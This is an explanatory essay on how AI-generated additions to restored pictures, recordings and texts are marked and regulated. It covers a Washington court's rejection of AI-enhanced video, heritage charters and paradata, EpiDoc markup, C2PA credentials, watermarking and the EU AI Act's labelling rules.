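A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on a phone. The video was blurred and had low resolution, so the defence hired an expert, who enhanced it with the commercial programs Topaz Video AI and Adobe Premiere Pro (Criminal Legal News, *When AI Invents the Pixels*). Washington courts apply the Frye test, which admits a new scientific technique only if specialists in the relevant field generally accept it. Film-makers widely use Topaz's software, but the judge held that the relevant specialists were forensic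 video analysts, who had not accepted it (Duane Morris, *Artificial . . . evidence?*).

The judge also objected that the software used "opaque methods" to represent what the model "thinks" should be shown. Admitting the video could confuse the issues and muddle eyewitness testimony, and arguing about how the program worked could lead to a trial within the trial. The false-memory experiment gives some support to the worry about testimony. Its participants saw an original and then an altered version, as witnesses or jurors might have done, and some of them confused the two.

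The ruling denied the defence a clearer picture but not the underlying evidence, because the original video was already before the court, as Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* notes. Any detail that appeared only in the enhanced version would have come from the software's predictions of how such scenes look. In a case about who moved first, an apparent gun in someone's hand could decide the verdict.

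The decision comes from a trial court, so it does not bind other judges. Its main ground could also weaken, because the Frye test depends on whether forensic analysts accept a method, and they may come to accept some AI tools. Before accepting a tool, they could film staged scenes with a good camera and a poor one, enhance the poor footage, and count how often the tool adds or removes an object that matters.

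## Rules and formats for marking what was added

The judge in the Puloka case could compare the enhanced video with the original because the court had both. People who find a restored picture or text online usually see only the restored version, so they depend on whatever mark came with it to tell what was added. Scholars, film-makers, software companies and the European Union have all proposed ways to mark additions. These methods take very different amounts of work, and some of the most detailed marks are the easiest to lose when somebody copies the file.

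### Recording the decisions

Between 2005 and 2007, a project at King's College London looked for a way to document the thinking behind 3D models of heritage sites. Its results became the basis of the London Charter, whose version 2.1 dates from February 2009. The project also developed the idea of paradata, which record the decisions behind a reconstruction and the evidence for them. They differ from metadata, which describe the file itself, such as its date and format.

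Under Principle 4 of the London Charter, teams should make clear whether a picture shows an object's existing state, a restoration based on evidence or a hypothetical reconstruction, and how uncertain that depiction is. They should also list their sources, explain why they chose one method over others, and show which hypotheses depend on one another.

Kachkine's nativity panel shows why paradata should record dependencies. Paradata for the infant's head would name the source of the face and note that the choice depends on the panel's attribution to the Master of the Prado Adoration. If an art historian later overturned that attribution, readers would know that the face was no longer justified either.

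A generative model's fills come without reasons, but the team can record the new decisions involved, such as the training pictures, the mask, the settings and the number of runs. If the program produced five fills and someone picked the third, the record should include that choice and the four rejected fills, so that readers can see how uncertain the reconstruction was.

The charter lets the team choose the form of the documentation. A report or a project website is enough, but someone who saves the picture doesn't get the documentation with it.

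The *International Principles of Virtual Archaeology (2011)*, better known as the Seville Principles, apply the charter's approach to archaeology. They come closer to requiring a mark in the picture itself, because under them viewers should be able to tell apart remains still in place, remains returned to their original position, parts rebuilt on original remains, and parts that exist only on a screen. ICOMOS, the body that adopted the Venice Charter, ratified the principles in 2017.

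Ratification of the Seville Principles did not create any way to check that projects follow them. *Project to Operationalize the Seville Principles* (Frischer and Bendicho, 2025) therefore proposes a voluntary register of projects, peer review and a Seal of Compliance for those that meet the standard. The seal would help a museum distinguish a careful reconstruction from an artist's impression, but it would help someone who finds the same picture on social media only if the picture carried the seal.

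Neither set of principles was written with generative AI in mind. As late as 2024, Tiribelli, Pansoni and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Cultural Heritage*, found that the heritage sector had no specific ethical guide to AI. Ocón, Yin and Luna (2025), in *Artificial insights or historical fidelity*, proposed one for movable heritage, meaning objects rather than sites. It has five main criteria:

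- cultural integrity and sensitivity
- accuracy and authenticity
- intellectual property rights
- sustainability and social impact
- governance and ethical accountability

Only the criterion of accuracy and authenticity directly concerns the line between restoration and fabrication, but the others cover harms that a label cannot prevent. If Loughrey had labelled the smiles on the Tuol Sleng portraits as his own additions, nobody would have mistaken them for evidence, but the pictures would still have offended the victims' families, whom nobody had consulted. Ocón and colleagues want teams to work with affected communities as well as experts.

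### Marks on the screen

Documentary film-makers have more detailed practical guidance. In 2023, archival producers, who find and check old footage for documentaries, began to worry about "fake archival" images in new films. The Archival Producers Alliance's *Best Practices for Use of Generative AI in Documentaries* (2024) warns that synthetic material could pass from film to film and permanently muddy the historical record.

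Under the guidelines, the production team should also put a temporary watermark on generated material while making a film, so that nobody mistakes it for archive footage. The team should keep a cue sheet, like the ones film-makers prepare for music. For each generated element, the sheet gives the prompt, the software version, the date, any reference material and the point in the film where it appears. This is a simple form of paradata, although it leaves out the reasons for each choice.

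Film-makers can mark added material for the audience with a caption, a small symbol, a distinctive frame around the picture, or a remark by the narrator. The Archival Producers Alliance advises against relying only on a notice at the beginning or end, because people show excerpts and viewers tune in late. A frame stays in any clip, but a narrator's remark is heard only if the clip includes it.

The guidelines also cover genuine material that AI has altered. Animating a photograph can falsely suggest that a film camera was present. Widening a photograph to fit a modern screen can add people or buildings that change its meaning.

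However, the guidelines exclude minor retouching, restoration and upscaling (increasing an image's resolution), and film-makers have to judge when such a change would mislead. This is a large exception, since the defence in the Puloka case had used upscaling software on its video. Programs that generate missing overtones or missing words are also described as restoration, so a rule that exempts "restoration" by name can exempt the kinds of invention that need a mark.

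The Producers Guild of America's *Spotlight on Work of the Archival Producers Alliance* (2025) describes a film whose director, Haley Watson, wanted its subject, Jaime, to read old diary entries. Jaime's voice had changed after they began taking hormones, so Watson used an AI voice generator to recreate the earlier voice, and Jaime took part throughout. The words came from the diary, and Jaime could judge whether the voice sounded right, which nobody can do for a recreation of Caruso's voice.

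### One line in print, in EpiDoc and as plain text

Scholars who publish ancient texts have the most precise marks of all, because they can mark a single letter. The first line of the Pilate stone shows how such a mark gets lost. An editor who follows the Leiden conventions and accepts Alföldy's reading as tentative would print it like this:

[nauti?]s Tiberieum

In EpiDoc, the tagging scheme for digital editions, the same line is:

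`<supplied reason="lost" cert="low">nauti</supplied>s Tiberieum`

The *supplied* element encloses the letters that the editor added, and its *reason* attribute records why. "Lost" corresponds to square brackets and "omitted" to pointed ones. The *cert* attribute records how certain the restoration is, and "low" corresponds to the question mark. The safe restoration *praef* in the third line would not have this attribute, so a computer could distinguish it from the doubtful *nauti*.

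Editors can also add a *resp* attribute that identifies who is responsible for a restoration. If editors used it to name models such as Aeneas, a historian could search a database for every letter that a model had proposed.

An EpiDoc file marks restored letters with tags instead of square brackets. A stylesheet, which is a set of display rules, adds the brackets when a browser shows the page. A program that needs only the words often discards the tags and keeps everything else, including the restored letters, which are then no longer marked as restored.

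| Version of the line | What the reader or program gets | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Printed edition | [nauti?]s Tiberieum | Nothing |
| Web page made from the EpiDoc file | [nauti?]s Tiberieum | Nothing, if the stylesheet is complete |
| Plain text with the tags removed | nautis Tiberieum | Every sign of the restoration |
| Plain text with a hyphen for each lost letter | -----s Tiberieum | The editor's proposal |
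| English translation without brackets | the Tiberieum for the sailors | Every sign of the restoration |

The brackets disappear in the third row. Printed brackets are ordinary characters, so they survive copying and pasting but are lost when someone strips out the punctuation. EpiDoc's tags hold more information, but one careless conversion can delete them. An underdot is usually stored as a separate character attached to the letter, as a Greek accent can be, so a program that strips all such characters to simplify the spelling removes both.

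Plain versions are useful because someone who searches for *nautis* will not find *[nauti]s* unless the database has a copy without brackets. The problem starts when that copy circulates as if it were the surviving text, or when developers train a model on it. Producing a version with hyphens in place of the restored letters takes only one extra rule in the conversion program, and users enter gaps into Ithaca the same way. If a database published both versions, developers could choose to train on surviving letters alone.

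### Signed records and hidden patterns

Pictures and recordings have no equivalent of brackets, so software companies put a mark in extra data inside the file or in the pixels or sound itself.

The best-known scheme for attaching extra data to an image is Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. When a program that supports the standard saves a picture, it lists which tool made the file, what the tool did and which earlier files it used. It also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the picture changes, and signs the list and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the file and whether the picture has changed since.

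The signature does not guarantee that the statements are true. A restorer could sign a file that lists a generated face as "colour correction". But an honest museum could use the format to record which region of a picture each action changed. Archives could also sign scans of genuine photographs. If the Auschwitz Memorial did so, people who suspected that one of its pictures was AI-generated could at least confirm that the Memorial had published it.

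Credentials are easy to lose, since a screenshot captures only what is on the screen, and a website may discard them when it re-saves a picture. Most genuine photographs have no credentials either, so their absence doesn't show whether a picture is genuine.

A watermark survives some of this copying because it is part of the image. In a simple version, a program uses a secret key to divide the pixels into two equal groups. It adds 1 to the brightness of each pixel in the first group and subtracts 1 from each pixel in the second. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so nobody can see the change. To detect the mark, a program subtracts the second group's total brightness from the first group's and divides by the number of pixels in the image. The result is about 1 for a marked picture and about 0 for an unmarked one.

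The picture's own light and dark areas also affect the result. If the brightness of the pixels has a standard deviation of 40, the typical error is

40 ÷ √(number of pixels)

so the test needs many pixels. Suppose a program filled a hole of 200 by 200 pixels in a mural and painted a bodhisattva's emblem of 20 by 20 pixels inside it. The whole photograph has a million pixels.

| Marked area | Area tested | Expected result | Typical error | Detectable? |
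|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | Whole photograph | 1 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Hole | Hole | 1 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Hole | Whole photograph | 0.04 | 0.04 | No |
| Hole | Emblem | 1 | 2 | No |

Real watermarks are much more sophisticated, but they too provide less evidence in a smaller area. A watermark can therefore show that a program has worked on a picture without showing that it invented the emblem. A text watermark usually works by slightly favouring certain words, so detecting it takes a passage much longer than the five letters of *nauti*.

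### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, makes some marking compulsory. It divides the work between two groups:

- Providers, who supply AI systems, must give synthetic images, sound, video and text a machine-readable mark and make it detectable.
- Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, must visibly label deep fakes. These are AI-generated or manipulated images, sound or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely seem authentic.

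Deployers must also label some AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The EU later amended the act to give existing generative systems more time. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) lists another deadline, 2 February 2027, for making different providers' watermark detectors work together. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

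The European Commission has also published a voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which contains technical commitments for providers, advice to deployers on designing labels, and an optional EU icon in three variants. The Commission and the board of member states judged the code adequate in July, though Reed Smith notes that signing it does not conclusively prove compliance.

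Providers do not have to mark the output when AI only helps with standard editing or does not substantially change the input or its meaning. Some exemption is unavoidable because an ordinary digital camera measures only one of three colours at each point and calculates the other two, so a rule covering every calculated pixel would apply to nearly all photographs.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret these rules with examples. The guidelines are not binding and don't directly discuss heritage restoration. The table is one interpretation of how they would apply to work like that in earlier sections if done today.

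| Change | Machine-readable mark from the provider | Visible label from the publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Blue paint across a scratch in a blue robe | No, this is pixel filling | No |
| An emblem or face painted into a hole in a fresco | Yes, this inserts an object or person | Yes, if viewers could take it for original paint |
| Colours added to a black-and-white photograph | No, the guidelines list this as a minor change | Depends on how it is presented |
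| Hiss removed from a disc | No | No |
| Generated overtones in Caruso's voice | Probably | Arguable |
| A smile added to a prisoner's face | Yes, this is a substantial change to a face | Yes |
| Five letters supplied in an inscription | No, short strings of letters are exempt | No, if an editor has reviewed them |

The line between the first two rows is sensible because it depends on what a change means, not how many pixels it covers, so an emblem that covers 1% of a hole can still require a mark. But the same program often fills a scratch and a face in one run, and software that has difficulty recognising a bodhisattva's emblem will also have difficulty detecting that it has changed one.

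A similar problem arises with sound. Noise removal is exempt only if it does not change the meaning. A program that turns "I did not see him" into "I did see him" therefore loses the exemption, but it cannot detect the mistake. The guidelines also do not count technical adjustments to a broadcast as deep fakes if they leave the words and the way of speaking unchanged. By analogy, BABE-2's version of Caruso is not clearly exempt, since it alters some of his slides and consonants.

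Exempting colourisation is the weakest part of the list. A program that colours a grey photograph, as with Klimt's lost paintings, invents much of what viewers see. The Commission seems to have changed its mind. Covington, a law firm that analysed the May draft, reports that the draft counted colourising as a change that needed a mark.

An invisible fill in a fresco could count as a deep fake even if the museum did not intend to deceive anyone, because the definition depends on how the picture appears to its likely audience. A clearly presented side-by-side display would probably not count as one. Evidently artistic, fictional or satirical works get a lighter rule, under which the notice must not spoil the work. A restored fresco would seldom qualify, even though the original is art, because the informative purpose takes priority under the guidelines when a work is both informative and creative.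 The new *Ambersons* scenes are harder to classify because they use replicas of dead actors in a fictional film, which allows the lighter rule, but an archive would show them to inform people about Welles's lost version.

The law doesn't require labels on images and recordings made before 2 August 2026, including the *Night Watch* strips and the coloured Klimts, although the European Commission encourages owners to label them. Systems built only for scientific research are exempt along with their output, but the exemption ends if an archive releases the output to the public. Providers don't have to mark the mesh of a 3D model, though they must mark AI-generated images and videos made from it.

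Invented photographs of Holocaust victims clearly fall under the rules. The guidelines specifically exclude realistic AI videos of the Holocaust shared on social media from the lighter treatment. Page owners who regularly earn money from such posts count as professionals and must label them, even if they are based outside the EU. Enforcing this against hundreds of small pages in other countries will be difficult. Someone who posts the same picture only as a hobby has no duty to label it. Platforms that only distribute other people's content also have no duties under Article 50. The Commission encourages them to preserve the marks but does not require it, although very large platforms have separate obligations under the EU's Digital Services Act.

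### One label or a mark for each change

The law treats marking mainly as a yes-or-no matter. Providers must show that AI generated or manipulated the content, but they don't have to record its full history. A single label is practical because someone scrolling on a phone can read it in a second but is unlikely to study a map of 5,612 repairs. Software can also add the label automatically, and one icon can work across many countries and languages.

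But a label for the whole file can make viewers trust it too little or too much. Some fans who heard that AI had helped to make "Now and Then" thought Lennon's voice was synthetic. In the false-memory experiment, edited pictures misled people even though a label described them as enhanced. Neither case tested the EU icon or measured a label's effect, but in both, people knew that software had processed the material and didn't know what it had changed.

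A label that covers everything also becomes less informative as AI tools spread. If a photograph with one dust spot removed and a wholly invented portrait carry the same icon, viewers will either ignore the icon or distrust both pictures. That distrust would help anyone who wants to dismiss genuine photographs of the camps. The exemption for minor edits reduces this problem, but a painting with one generated face still gets the same icon as a painting that never existed.

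Marks for each region show which parts were added, and in many cases the information they require already exists. An inpainting program needs a mask before it can start, and Ithaca requires the positions of the missing letters as input. Software for extending recordings estimates where the surviving frequencies end. Each tool should save this boundary between old and new with its result, because doing so would take very little effort and working it out afterwards can be impossible.

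Marking the changed region doesn't work for every method. Cho and colleagues' network for orchestral discs regenerates the whole recording, and a colouriser affects every point in a photograph, so the mark would cover the entire file and be no better than a single label. In such cases, access to the untouched original is more useful, because people can compare the two versions.

Marking a region as added does not show how far to trust what is inside it, and plain brackets in a transcription of the Pilate stone have the same limitation. EpiDoc's certainty attribute records that level of trust, and a picture could similarly include a confidence grade and a source for each fill. An uncertainty map could inform the grade but should not decide it, since a model can repeat the same mistake in every run.

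Museums could both display a short notice that a picture contains generated parts and let people tap the screen to outline those parts and see the evidence for each. For the few additions that change the meaning, such as a face or an emblem, the safest mark is one built into the image. A neutral tone or a coloured outline around the fill will survive a screenshot, and only cropping or deliberate editing will remove it.

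Museums could test the two approaches on visitors before choosing one. One group would see a restored fresco with a single "AI-generated" label, another would see it with the fills outlined, and a third would see it with neither. The museum could then ask everyone, preferably a week later, which parts were original, and count how often each group mistook generated parts for old paint, or the reverse.
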